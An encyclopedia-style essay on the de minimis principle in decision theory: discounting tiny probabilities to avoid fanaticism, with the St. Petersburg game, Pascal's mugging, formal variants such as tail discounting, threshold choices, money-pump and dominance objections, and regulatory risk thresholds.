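# The de minimis principle: ignoring tiny probabilities to escape fanaticism

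## Why ignore a tiny probability at all?

The de minimis principle is a proposed rule that an agent making decisions under risk may, or should, ignore a possibility whose probability is small enough, however much is at stake. Risk analysts call a risk small enough to ignore a *de minimis risk*. Philosophers call the rule probability discounting, or Nicolausian discounting after the eighteenth-century mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. The threshold is the probability below which the rule applies. The rule affects choices, not beliefs. An agent who gives an event one chance in a billion still believes that, but decides as if the chance were zero.

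Its defenders want it mainly as protection against a consequence of the standard theory of rational choice. In that theory an option is a *prospect*, a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities, and each outcome has a *utility*, a number for how good it is. The *expected utility* of a prospect is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(X) = Σ p(o) · u(o), summed over the outcomes o of X.

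A rational agent, on this view, picks the prospect with the highest expected utility.

The essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* compares several charities. Charity A will save one life for certain. Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves nobody. If utility is the number of lives saved, B has an expected utility of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, against 1 for A, and many people would accept that B is the better choice. But a 0.1% chance of saving 10,000 people also has an expected utility of 10, and so does Charity Z, which has a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ people. A donor who maximizes expected utility therefore prefers Z to A, even though Z will almost certainly save nobody and the person A would have saved will die.

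*Fanaticism* is the general view behind that choice, that any sure good is worse than a chance of a large enough good, however tiny the chance. Formally, for every probability p above zero and every finite utility u, there is a utility U such that a chance p of U, and otherwise nothing, is better than u for certain. Expected utility theory implies this as long as utility has no upper limit, since p · U exceeds u whenever U exceeds u/p.

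### The St. Petersburg game

The trouble first came to light in a gambling puzzle. A player flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on flip n, she wins 2ⁿ dollars, and the probability of its happening on flip n is 1/2ⁿ. Each possible length of the game then adds exactly one dollar to the expected value:

½ · 2 + ¼ · 4 + ⅛ · 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

Someone who maximizes expected money should pay any finite fee to play. Yet half of all players win $2, and three quarters win no more than $4. A player who pays $1 million gets her money back only if the first 19 flips land tails, which has a probability of 1 in 524,288.

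Now suppose she ignores every outcome less likely than 1 in 1,000. She still counts a game that ends on flip 9, which has probability 1/512, but ignores one that ends on flip 10, which has probability 1/1,024, and all longer games. Each of the nine remaining outcomes contributes a dollar, so the game is worth $9. Their probabilities add up to 511/512, and if she rescales them to sum to 1, the value becomes 9 × 512/511, or about $9.02. The value is not very sensitive to the threshold. At one in a million, the game is worth about $19, which a sensible person might still pay.

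Some other ways to resist the infinite price work only on the version above. Extra money matters less to the rich, so the utility of the prizes may grow more slowly than their dollar value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, one can avoid this objection by restating the game with prizes of 2ⁿ units of utility. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that anyone who offers the game is a liar, since nobody has an unlimited bank. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson answered that a player who gives the offer any credence above zero must still multiply that credence by infinity.

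The problem also arises without an infinite expected value. Pruss (2023) considers a game that stops after a fixed number of flips and pays nothing if heads has not come up by then. With dollar prizes, a game cut off after N flips has an expected value of N dollars, so by expected value even a ruinous fee is worth paying if the game is long enough. In Pruss's example, the player must undergo a decade of torture to play. Pruss counts this in favour of neglecting small probabilities. The inference is reasonable because, without the infinite sum, the small probabilities of large prizes are what remain to explain the puzzle.

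### Pascal's mugging

The second standard case, Pascal's mugging, involves only finite quantities. Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the name in 2007, as Balfour notes in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, and Bostrom (2009) turned the case into a dialogue in *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. In the version in Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), the payment is a thousand quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days of life in the "Seventh Dimension". Bostrom's Pascal has an unbounded utility function and counts two happy days as twice as good as one.

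If Pascal's credence in the promise, his degree of belief that the stranger will keep it, is 10⁻¹⁵, the offer is worth 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁵ = 1,000 expected happy days, which is surely more than the wallet. Pascal might protest that his credence is really 10⁻³⁰. The offer is then worth a trillionth of a day, and he keeps his money until the stranger promises 10³³ days, which brings the expected value back to 1,000. If the wallet is worth k days to Pascal and his credence is c, any promise of more than k/c days has a higher expected value than the wallet. Lowering c raises this threshold, but the stranger can promise a larger number just as easily.

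An agent who discounts tiny probabilities has a better answer. If her threshold is one in a million, she treats a credence of 10⁻¹⁵ as zero, so the stranger's promise has no expected value for her, however many happy days it includes.

This protection covers only probabilities below the threshold. A more persuasive stranger might promise only 10⁸ happy days, but with a story good enough to earn a credence of one in 100,000. The offer is again worth 1,000 expected days, and because the credence is above the threshold, the discounter pays, just as Pascal does. A stranger can therefore still exploit the discounter by making a lie more believable instead of bigger.

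Ignoring all tiny probabilities can also mean rejecting bets worth taking. In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek compares the mugging with a case called Moonshot, in which a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children. In exchange for some pocket change, she will release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days' time. Kaczmarek would refuse the mugger but accept the warlord's offer, even if the two offers had equal expected value. An agent who considers only the size of a probability cannot do both when the two probabilities are equally tiny. Kaczmarek instead proposes that agents may ignore *outlandish* possibilities, meaning those that fit only with pictures of the world to which the agents give almost no credence.

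Pascal may not need a new rule to refuse the mugger, because he may simply have overestimated the chance that the mugger will keep his promise. Peter Baumann, whom Kosonen discusses, argues that Pascal's credence should fall faster than the promise grows. If every tenfold increase in the offer cuts his credence more than tenfold, raising the offer lowers its expected value. Robin Hanson gave a reason for such a penalty: in a world of very many people, few can control the fate of all the others, so a claim to such power should be penalized in proportion to their number. Kosonen points out that this penalty is weaker when the mugger offers to prolong Pascal's own life, because it is less surprising that a person should have control over their own future. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, propose a "many muggers" reply, also within classical decision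 theory. Such replies may well answer the mugger, but they don't help with the St. Petersburg game, where the coin fixes the probabilities and the player has no room to doubt them.

### Bernoulli's letter

Discounting tiny probabilities is as old as the St. Petersburg problem. Nicolaus Bernoulli put the problem to Pierre Rémond de Montmort in September 1713, with a die in place of the coin. A player rolls until a six appears and receives 1 coin if it comes on the first roll, 2 if on the second, 4 if on the third, and so on. Montmort saw no difficulty, so Bernoulli did the calculation for him in a reply dated 20 February 1714, which Richard Pulskamp translates in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game*. If the player's expectation is x, the game is worth 2x after a failed first roll, because every prize has doubled. The first roll fails five times in six, so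 x = (1 + 5 · 2x)/6, which gives x = −1/4.

Bernoulli took the impossible result as a sign that the expectation was infinite or more, yet a player who paid that much would be certain to lose. He concluded that the fair value of a gamble is not always its average payoff, because cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", even when they carry a very great expectation. He reasoned the same way about large lotteries with one or two great prizes, concluding that a ticket is worth less than an equal share of the prize money.

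The Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer offered a different explanation in 1728. He replaced the die with a coin, kept the prizes at 1, 2, 4 and so on, and supposed that wealth beyond 2²⁴ coins, about 17 million, would give him no further pleasure. With the prizes capped there, the game is worth 13 coins. Bernoulli replied that no person of good sense would pay even 20 coins, because such a person regards the big win as impossible and the loss as certain, not because of how much pleasure millions can buy. But he admitted that he could not say where a probability becomes small enough to count as nothing, since there is hardly more reason to choose 1/100 than 1/99. Cramer answered that he could ask himself how much money would content him, but he could never fix the point at which a probability becomes zero.

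Cramer's cap is the precursor of *bounded utility*, the main rival to discounting today. If utility has a ceiling, a chance p of any outcome adds at most p times that ceiling, so a tiny enough chance cannot outweigh a substantial sure good. Kosonen argues that the main problem with bounded utility arises when it is combined with the view that a population's value is the sum of its members' well-being, because the combination favours some prospects that are better for no one and worse for some.

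### Why one should discount, and why one may

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton revived Nicolaus Bernoulli's answer and named it Nicolausian discounting. Wikipedia's *Nicolausian discounting* quotes his definition: "small probabilities should be discounted down to zero before maximizing expected utility." Monton argues that people who maximize expected utility in the St. Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging will very probably end up needlessly poor and close to death, and he concludes that we should not be maximizers.

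The argument counts against a common defence of maximizing expected utility, that it gives the best results in the long run. Over enough trials, the average gain per trial is very likely to be close to the expected value. But a person with limited money and one lifetime doesn't get enough trials when the probability of winning is one in 524,288, let alone 10⁻¹⁵.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, by Beckstead and Thomas, gives an example of needless risk. A man has one year to live. The devil offers him ten happy years with probability 0.999, and otherwise immediate death. He can then trade this for a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years on offer by ten and cuts his probability of getting them by 0.1%. His expected years grow by a factor of 9.99 each time, so someone who maximizes expected years accepts every trade. After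 50,000 trades, his chance of surviving the night is below one in 10²¹. If he had stopped after ten, he would have had ten billion years with a probability above 0.99.

Monton's argument will not persuade a committed maximizer, who can reply that he chose well and was unlucky. The discounter faces a more awkward problem. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, she should still accept the first 6,904 trades, because her chance of survival stays just above the threshold until then. These trades leave her with a 99.9% chance of dying. If maximizing is wrong because it leads to probable and needless ruin, then many choices that discounting permits are wrong for the same reason. She must also refuse the next trade, however many years the devil adds to it, and so deny that a big enough prize can always make up for a tiny loss of probability. That principle is hard to give up, but combined with transitivity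 (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), it leads to fanaticism.

Nicholas J. J. Smith argued for a milder view, on different grounds, five years before Monton in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014). His principle of *rationally negligible probabilities* holds that for any lottery in any decision problem there is some positive number ε such that the agent need not consider outcomes less likely than ε. Smith reasons that everyone agrees one should ignore outcomes of probability zero, but that a norm that mentions an exact value must allow some tolerance, because nobody can demand infinite precision of a decision-maker. Probabilities cannot be negative, so the tolerance extends from zero to ε, and an agent who ignores every outcome in that range satisfies the norm.

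Smith says that each lottery has its own cut-off, ε. If a single cut-off applied to every lottery, an agent might ignore half a million separate one-in-a-million dangers.

Smith designed the method, which he calls Truncation, for the Pasadena game, a variant of the St. Petersburg game. If the first heads comes on flip n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n units of utility when n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n when n is even. The expected value is 1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …, a series whose total depends on the order of its terms, so the game has no definite value. Ignoring outcomes less likely than 1 in 1,000 leaves nine terms, which add up to about 0.75 in any order.

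The appeal to precision is most persuasive where exact probabilities are unavailable. In a coin game they are available, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, it is harder to show that an agent must not use them. Smith's principle does not forbid using them, so someone who follows it can still pay her savings for one round of the St. Petersburg game without being irrational by its standard. Yoaav Isaacs has also argued that Smith's principles can lead an agent to take great risks for very little reward.

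Monton claims that we *should* discount tiny probabilities, while Smith claims only that we *may*. Smith's permission is enough for Pascal to keep his wallet without being irrational. But to show that paying would be a mistake, he needs Monton's requirement, which the argument from precision does not establish.

Kosonen has done the most to work out what either claim implies, and she criticizes discounting as much as she develops it. In her thesis, she looks for the most plausible version of the rule and uses discounting to resist the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one of excellent lives. She also shows that agents who discount are vulnerable to money pumps, series of choices in which their own preferences lead them to a worse result than they could have had.

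## Writing the rule: what to ignore, and below which probability

Anyone who adopts probability discounting has to decide exactly what to ignore. Monton admits that he has no complete decision theory to offer, and Kosonen tests several ways of writing one. The examples below treat each dollar as one unit of utility and use a threshold of 1 in 1,000, which is higher than any serious proposal but keeps the numbers readable.

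### Ignoring outcomes

The simplest rule, which Kosonen calls naive discounting, drops every outcome whose probability is below the threshold and rescales the probabilities of the rest. It is the rule used to value the St. Petersburg game at $9.02.

Suppose a lottery has 10,000 tickets, each winning a different prize, from $1 up to $10,000. A ticket has an expected value of about $5,000. But each prize has a probability of 1 in 10,000, so the agent ignores all of them and has no remaining probabilities to scale up. She could lower her threshold until she no longer ignores every prize, but then which risks she takes seriously would depend on how many prizes a lottery has. And no threshold above zero helps with Kosonen's example of an ideal dart thrown at a board where every point yields a different utility, since the dart has zero probability of hitting any particular point.

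The rule also depends on how one divides up the outcomes. A 0.002 chance of $1,000 is above the threshold and is worth $2. If it is replaced with four separate chances of 0.0005, at prizes of $1,000, $1,001, $1,002 and $1,003, the agent is just as likely to win and never wins less. But each prize's probability is below the threshold, so the whole prospect is worth nothing under the rule.

Kosonen proposes treating two outcomes as one whenever the agent has no preference between them. An agent who likes an apple exactly as much as a dollar adds their probabilities. Describing a prize in more detail, such as by the minute it arrives, then can't make it negligible. The proposal doesn't help with the four prizes, because the agent prefers $1,003 to $1,002.

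### Ignoring states

An agent could ignore improbable *states* instead of improbable outcomes. States are the possible facts that determine what each option yields, such as which number is drawn. The two methods can give different results. If an option pays $1,000 on any of four numbers, each with a probability of 0.0005, the probability of winning $1,000 is 0.002. With a threshold between those two probabilities, an agent who ignores improbable outcomes would still consider the prize, but one who ignores improbable states would ignore all four winning numbers.

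States, too, become negligible if one divides them finely enough. Kosonen therefore considers merging any states in which the options' utilities are the same. The trouble is that the division then depends on which options the agent is comparing. Suppose a machine draws a number from 1 to 2,000, and there are three options:

| Number drawn | 1 | 2 | 3 to 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
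| B | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| C | $20,000 | $1 | $1 |

When the agent compares A with B, the numbers 1 and 2 form a single state with a probability of 0.001, which is just high enough to count. A is then worth $20, and she prefers it to B. When she compares B with C, the number 1 is a separate state with a probability of 0.0005, so she ignores it and prefers B's $10 to C's $1. When she compares C with A, the numbers 1 and 2 are separate states, so she ignores both and prefers C's $1 to A's nothing. She therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

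She could avoid cyclic preferences by dividing the states once, for all the available options together. With all three options available, she ignores the numbers 1 and 2 and chooses B. But if C becomes unavailable, she switches to A, even though she would not have chosen C. Kosonen also tries comparing each option separately with the status quo, and finds that the agent may then prefer an option that is never better than its rival and sometimes worse. Moving from outcomes to states does not solve the problem of division, and it makes preferences less stable.

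### Ignoring the tails

A better approach is to ignore the extremes of a prospect instead of its improbable parts. *Tail discounting*, which Kosonen takes from Beckstead and Thomas, begins by lining up the possible outcomes from worst to best, giving each a length equal to its probability. The agent cuts 0.001 off each end of the line. If a cut falls in the middle of an outcome, she removes only the part beyond the cut. She then scales up what remains and takes its expected utility. If Q(s) is the utility at point s on a line from 0 to 1, and t is the threshold, the value of the prospect is

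1/(1 − 2t) · ∫ Q(s) ds, taken from t to 1 − t.

If two prospects tie, their undiscounted expected utilities can break the tie.

Kosonen also describes a rounding form, which she calls stochastic discounting. The agent keeps the probability of an extreme outcome but shrinks its size. To do this, the agent finds the largest gain that they have at least a 0.001 chance of equalling or beating, and treats any larger gain as if it were only that large. They do the same for losses.

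| Prospect | Expected value | Ignoring outcomes | Removing tails | Rounding tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 different prizes | $5,000.50 | undefined | $5,000.50 | $5,000.50 |
| 0.002 chance of $1,000 | $2 | $2 | $1.002 | $2 |
| Four 0.0005 chances of $1,000 to $1,003 | $2.003 | $0 | $1.0025 | $2.0025 |
| St. Petersburg game | infinite | $9.02 | $9.99 | $11 |

Both forms fix both faults. The lottery keeps its value, because only a few prizes at the extremes are lost or shrunk. Splitting the $1,000 prize into four slightly different ones no longer matters, because both forms use the chance of doing at least that well, which is still 0.002 for the four prizes together.

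The two forms differ near the threshold. Removing the tails always takes 0.001 of probability from the best outcomes, so a prize with a probability of 0.002 loses half its weight, and the value of a prize rises gradually from zero as its probability passes the threshold. With rounding, the value jumps at the threshold. A 0.000999 chance of $1,000,000 is worth nothing, while a 0.001 chance is worth $1,000, so the agent would pay almost $1,000 for an extra one-in-a-million chance. Removing the tails seems more sensible for a choice between two simple gambles.

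Rounding also needs a zero point from which to measure gains and losses. Suppose someone with $200,000 is offered a gamble that will probably win her $10 but has a 0.0005 chance of losing her $100,000. If the zero point is her present wealth, she ignores the loss and accepts. If the zero point is having no money, the loss still leaves her with a positive amount, so she counts it in full and declines.

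Tail discounting also has a weakness. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett, 2024) compares a charity that will certainly save 1,000 lives with research that has a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ lives. A tail discounter prefers the charity. Now suppose there is already a 0.01 chance that 10²⁷ lives will come about whatever she does. An outcome that good is no longer in the tail, so she counts the research's tiny contribution and prefers the research.

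Barrett is inclined to apply the cuts to the difference an option makes to the status quo. That restores the preference for the charity, but the agent's preferences now shift whenever the status quo does. Suppose she has $1,000,000 and accepts a 0.0008 chance of losing it in return for a sure $50. This becomes her new status quo, and she accepts the same trade again. Her total risk is now 0.0016, which is above the threshold, so she will pay to undo both trades. If she also paid a small fee for each of them, she ends up where she started but with less money. Cibinel's *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) presents the choice between fanatical verdicts and cyclic preferences as a general dilemma.

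### Where to put the threshold

Three writers have proposed specific thresholds. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, because that was the probability that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which reasonable people usually ignore. In 1785 the philosopher and mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the chances that a man of 47 and a man of 37 would die within a day. Monton chose about 1 in 2 quadrillion (2 × 10¹⁵), because he is willing to ignore the chance that a fair coin will land tails about fifty times in a row.

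Barrett notes that one can calibrate a threshold by asking how much the St. Petersburg game should be worth. The price changes so little with the threshold that this test hardly separates the three proposals. The game is worth about $13 under Buffon's threshold, $17 under Condorcet's and $50 under Monton's. The choice matters much more in Pascal's mugging. If Pascal gives the stranger's promise of 10¹⁸ happy days a credence of 10⁻¹⁵, he can ignore it under Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold. But 10⁻¹⁵ is about twice Monton's threshold, so under Monton's rule the promise still counts and Pascal should hand over his wallet.

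Buffon and Condorcet appeal to risks that people ignore in daily life. But a man who doesn't think about dying today may have nothing useful to do about it, and he might still pay a small sum to remove the risk. The habit shows that people leave such dangers out of everyday planning, but it doesn't show that they should ignore them however high the stakes.

Monton thinks the threshold is up to each person, a view Kosonen describes as "subjective within reason" in the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. That is plausible for someone gambling with her own money, since people also differ in how much risk they tolerate. Kosonen finds it less plausible in ethics, where the question is which prospect is better, not which one a particular person prefers. Two officials with different thresholds may disagree about whether a safety measure is worth its cost even when they agree on every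 probability and value.

Any exact threshold also looks arbitrary. Nicolaus Bernoulli could find no reason to choose 1/100 over 1/99. Barrett replies that the threshold is vague, like the boundary between a heap of sand and a few grains. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but it doesn't follow that a single grain is a heap. Similarly, no small reduction seems to make a probability negligible, yet some probabilities clearly are negligible and others clearly are not. This vagueness also gives Barrett an answer to the devil's trades. The principle that a big enough prize can make up for a slight loss of probability holds when both probabilities are clearly above the threshold, but it fails somewhere in the vague region below.

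Vagueness is a good answer to the complaint about 1/100 and 1/99, but it does less to settle the dispute between Buffon and Monton, whose thresholds differ by a factor of 200 billion. If the vague region covers that whole range, the rule is unclear about most of the improbable events people argue over. If the region is narrower, someone still has to explain why it lies where it does. Even with a vague threshold, the agent has to decide when to stop trading in the devil's sequence.

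### When one choice leads to another

Suppose the discounter uses the form of tail discounting that removes the tails. She can have $100 for certain or a 0.01 chance of $1,000,000. The gamble is worth about $9,018 to her, so she takes it. Now suppose she will receive her choice only if a spinner stops on red, which has a probability of 1/20. The gamble is now a 0.0005 chance of $1,000,000, which she ignores. She prefers the other option, a 0.05 chance of $100, which is worth about $4.91 to her.

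This reversal violates *Independence*, one of the axioms from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility theory. The axiom says that if X is better than Y, then a gamble that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise is better than one that gives Y with probability p and Z otherwise. Here Z is nothing, and p is 1/20. The axiom is attractive because if the spinner misses red, the choice makes no difference, and if it stops on red, the agent has the same options she had at first. Discounting violates the axiom because mixing a gamble with other possibilities can push any of its probabilities below the threshold.

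Kosonen uses a money pump designed by Johan Gustafsson to show how this can cost an agent money. In a version with these numbers, the agent starts with a ticket that pays $100 if the spinner stops on red. Before the spin, a trader offers to seal the ticket for $1, so that she can never exchange it. She knows in advance that if she refuses and red comes up, the trader will offer her the 0.01 chance of $1,000,000 in exchange for her $100.

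She reasons backwards from the second offer. If it comes, she will accept it, because she prefers the gamble to $100. Leaving the ticket unsealed therefore gives her a 0.0005 chance of $1,000,000, which is worth nothing to her now. The sealed ticket is worth about $3.91 to her, even after the $1 fee, so she pays to stop herself from making a trade that she would want to make. But if she had refused both offers, she would have had the same ticket and an extra dollar, wherever the spinner stopped.

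A defender might say that the agent never really had the option of refusing both offers, since she knew she would accept the second. Kosonen answers that the agent's own preferences ruled out that option, and the argument calls those preferences into question.

If she didn't look ahead, she would refuse the seal, take the gamble if red came up, and pay nothing. But Kosonen reverses the order of the trades so that this agent pays too. She starts with the gamble on red, pays to exchange it for $100 on red, and, if red comes up, pays again to get the gamble back.

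*Resolute choice* is a more serious way out. A resolute agent makes the best plan at the start and keeps to it unless something unexpected happens. She would plan to refuse both offers, and if red came up she would keep her $100. Kosonen accepts that this result is tolerable, but thinks the result is not tolerable when the improbable outcome is a disaster.

Suppose there is a 0.002 chance that an alarm will sound. If it does, the agent must choose between nothing and a gamble with a 0.49 chance of losing $1,000,000 and a 0.51 chance of winning $1. If it doesn't, she gets $1 in any case. Beforehand, the chance that planning to gamble will lead to the loss is 0.00098, just under the threshold, so she ignores it and plans to take the gamble because it slightly raises her chance of getting $1. If the alarm then sounds, being resolute means sticking to that plan and accepting an almost even chance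 of losing $1,000,000 for a chance at $1. The same reasoning would apply if the loss were a thousand times greater.

This is the most damaging of Kosonen's cases, because it doesn't need a trader. An agent who rejects resolute choice would still bind herself to the gamble in advance if she could. A defender could reply that calling this irrational only repeats the objection to ignoring a 0.00098 chance of disaster. Even so, the discounter must either carry out a plan that looks terrible once the alarm sounds or know from the start that she will abandon it.

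Arif Ahmed proposed *self-regulation* for agents with cyclic preferences. Under this policy, an agent avoids any option that could lead, through her own later choices, to a result she would reject if she could choose among all the results now. Kosonen extends it to plans. In the spinner case, the agent would most like to keep the unsealed ticket and refuse the later exchange. But sealing the ticket wastes a dollar, and leaving it unsealed leads her to the gamble. She would reject both plans, so the policy gives her no guidance.

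A narrower policy would forbid only plans that cost more than another plan with the same prospects. This stops the agent from paying for the seal, but Kosonen points out that the trader can get around it by slightly changing the odds on the sealed ticket. The agent is then no longer buying exactly what she already had, so the policy allows the purchase, and she pays almost as much as before.

### Fanatics lose money too

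Barrett replies that fanatics are vulnerable to a worse money pump, which he takes from Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs. It uses two independent St. Petersburg games. The first pays the usual 2ⁿ dollars, and the second pays a dollar more at every stage. A fanatic who holds the first will pay a small fee to exchange it for the second. The second game is then played and pays some finite amount, say $17. But the fanatic values an unplayed St. Petersburg game above any finite amount, so she will pay as much as the trader asks to return to the first game. She then holds the game she started with and has lost an arbitrarily large sum. The discounter values the first game at about $10, so she keeps the $17.

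Barrett concludes that money pumps give no reason to prefer fanaticism to discounting, and may even favor discounting. The comparison is fair, but the two pumps differ in what they require as well as in the size of the loss. The fanatic's pump needs a game with infinitely many possible prizes, while the discounter's needs only a spinner, a few dollars and two offers. Barrett also acknowledges that agents with bounded utility can avoid these inconsistencies, so the argument defends discounting against fanaticism but not against its oldest rival, Cramer's cap on utility.

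## Checking the rule against dominance and small risks that add up

Money pumps test a rule over a series of choices. A simpler test uses a single choice between two options, one of which is plainly better. *Statewise dominance* is the principle that an option at least as good in every possible state, and better in some, should be preferred. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, show that an agent who completely ignores improbable states will violate it. They compare two options across three states, using numbers that only rank the outcomes:

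| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The probability of state 3 is below the threshold. An agent who ignores that state sees no difference between A and B, although A is never worse than B and is better in state 3.

To show that such choices can arise in practice, Lundgren and Stefánsson describe a risk analyst who ranks paints for a playground by their health risks alone. One paint contains a chemical that can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. The other does not cause cancer, and the paints are otherwise identical. In state 3, a child with the condition plays there. If that is improbable enough, an analyst who follows the rule will report that the two paints are equally safe.

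### Breaking ties

The natural repair is to let ignored possibilities break ties. The agent compares the discounted values first and considers the improbable states only if those values are equal. She then picks the safe paint. Fanaticism does not return, because a tiny chance can decide only between options that are otherwise equal. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) makes a similar distinction about how to act when unsure which moral theory is true. A theory with low credence may reasonably serve as a tiebreaker, and fanaticism begins only when such theories systematically dominate the decision.

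Tiebreaking works only if the discounted values never rank the worse option higher. Tail discounting meets this condition. If A is at least as likely as B to reach any given level of value, then A is at least as good as B at every point on the line from worst outcome to best, and cutting the same lengths off both lines cannot put B ahead. With the tiebreaker, tail discounting therefore satisfies *stochastic dominance* as well, the principle that an option should be preferred if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some. Ignoring states also meets the condition, as long as the agent divides the states once and ignores the same ones for every option.

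Naive discounting ranks the single $1,000 prize strictly above the four slightly better prizes with the same total probability, so there is no tie to break. Kosonen's method of comparing each option with the status quo has the same fault.

Expected utility can also fail to break ties when it is infinite. Suppose one St. Petersburg game pays a dollar more than another whenever the coin takes more than 20 flips to land heads. A tail discounter with a threshold of 1 in 1,000 values the two games equally. Both also have infinite expected utility, so she needs to apply dominance directly to break the tie.

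If the safe paint costs a cent more, the options are no longer tied, so even a good tiebreaker has no effect and the discounter buys the paint that can cause cancer. This does not violate dominance, since the cheaper paint is better in almost every state, but Lundgren and Stefánsson object that protection against a very small risk can still be worth its price. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, raises a related problem: an agent who excludes a state will not take any bet on it. The analyst would refuse to pay a cent for a ticket worth a fortune if the child fell ill. A defender has to accept such verdicts, because the rule is meant to make agents refuse to pay for tiny chances.

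Beckstead and Thomas find that theories that accept long odds for the sake of enormous gains also conflict with dominance principles. The fanatic in Barrett's money pump, for instance, thinks an unplayed St. Petersburg game is better than each of its possible results.

### Great risks for tiny rewards

In a 2016 paper in *Mind*, Yoaav Isaacs used dominance differently, to argue against Nicholas Smith's principle of rationally negligible probabilities. He argued that anyone who neglects small probabilities must either violate dominance or be willing to take arbitrarily great risks for arbitrarily little reward.

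A fixed threshold of one in a million makes the danger easy to see. Suppose an agent has a long list of numbered offers. Offer n pays a hundred-millionth of a dollar and carries a 1/n chance of death, independently of the others. For every offer from number 1,000,001 to number 100,000,000, the risk is below her threshold. Whatever she does about the rest, accepting any one of these offers makes her slightly richer in every state she takes seriously. If she reasons this way about each offer, she accepts them all. Her chance of survival is then

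(1 − 1/1,000,001) · (1 − 1/1,000,002) · … · (1 − 1/100,000,000) = 1,000,000/100,000,000 = 1%.

She has accepted a 99% chance of death for 99 cents.

She could avoid this by evaluating the offers as a package, since their combined chance of death is far above the threshold. But then she must give up the dominance reasoning, because at some point she has to refuse an offer that would leave her better off in every state she would take seriously if she considered that offer alone.

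Nicholas Smith does not fix one threshold for all decisions, so for a finite list he can choose a threshold below the smallest risk, and the agent then ignores none of the dangers. An infinite list has no smallest risk. Any single threshold above zero leaves infinitely many offers below it, enough to make death as probable as one likes, and the payments can shrink fast enough to total less than a cent. He could give each offer its own threshold, lower than that offer's risk, but then the agent would again ignore nothing.

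In his reply, also published in *Mind* in 2016, Smith questioned whether his view has the implication Isaacs described, which led him to ask whether infinite decisions are legitimate. He also argued that even if it does, the implication is not undesirable.

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) gives independent support for caution about infinite decisions. It describes six puzzles about them, none with a generally accepted solution. It also argues that Dutch books, sets of bets that together guarantee a loss, prove nothing about an agent's rationality in infinite cases. If so, an agent might be rational about each offer on an endless list even though accepting them all is disastrous. Smith cannot dismiss every case involving infinity, because he designed his method for the Pasadena game, which has infinitely many possible outcomes. But he can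 distinguish a single choice with infinitely many outcomes from an infinite series of choices.

The reply therefore gives a flexible cut-off some protection, but it does not help the fixed thresholds of Buffon, Condorcet and Monton, because a finite list can defeat each of them. The suggestion that the implication is tolerable is also hard to accept when the agent exchanges her life for 99 cents.

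### Ten deaths below the threshold

Regulators face a similar problem when a small risk falls on many people. *Why De Minimis?* (Adler 2007) documents the use of risk thresholds by many US agencies. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency must consider stricter emissions standards if a pollutant adds more than 1 in a million to the lifetime cancer risk of the most exposed person. The workplace safety agency does not regulate a carcinogen if the added risk over a working lifetime is well below 1 in 1,000. Engineers design many levees to withstand only floods up to the size that has a 1% chance of being exceeded in any year.

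In 2002, the philosopher Martin Peterson reviewed ways of justifying such thresholds, and Lundgren and Stefánsson take up his discussion. The simplest way is to pick a number, such as 10⁻⁶, but Peterson finds any exact number arbitrary, as Nicolaus Bernoulli did.

Another proposal is to ignore a risk if science could never establish whether the harm occurred. Peterson objects with an example from Sven Ove Hansson. Three substances each raise the probability of death by half a percentage point, the first from almost 0% to 0.5%, the second from 1% to 1.5%, and the third from 10% to 10.5%. In a large enough group, investigators could identify the individual victims of the first substance. For the second, they could tell only that about a third of the deaths were due to exposure. They could not distinguish the effect of the third from random variation. Each substance adds the same risk, but whether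 investigators can detect the harm depends on how many people were dying anyway.

A third proposal permits artificial risks no greater than natural risks of the same type. But some natural risks are serious, such as the risk from radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground. Some artificial risks also have no natural counterpart. Peterson prefers a vague threshold, and considers a lifetime risk of 10⁻¹² clearly below it.

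Lundgren and Stefánsson answer that even a vague threshold must depend on how many people bear the risk. In a village of 100 people, a lifetime risk of 10⁻⁴ each means 0.01 expected deaths. In a world of 10²⁰ people, a risk of 10⁻¹² each would mean 100 million expected deaths.

The same dependence leads to their main objection. Suppose the threshold is 10⁻⁶ and a new chemical gives each of 100 million people a 10⁻⁷ chance of dying. Each person's risk is negligible under the rule, but the expected number of deaths is ten, and if the risks are independent, the probability that at least one person dies is above 99.99%. A regulator who applies the rule locally therefore ignores a nearly certain death. Applying it globally requires considering the whole population over time, including the effects of other chemicals that people may introduce later. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that no ordinary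 decision-maker can do this, and that one who may choose either level will reach contradictory conclusions.

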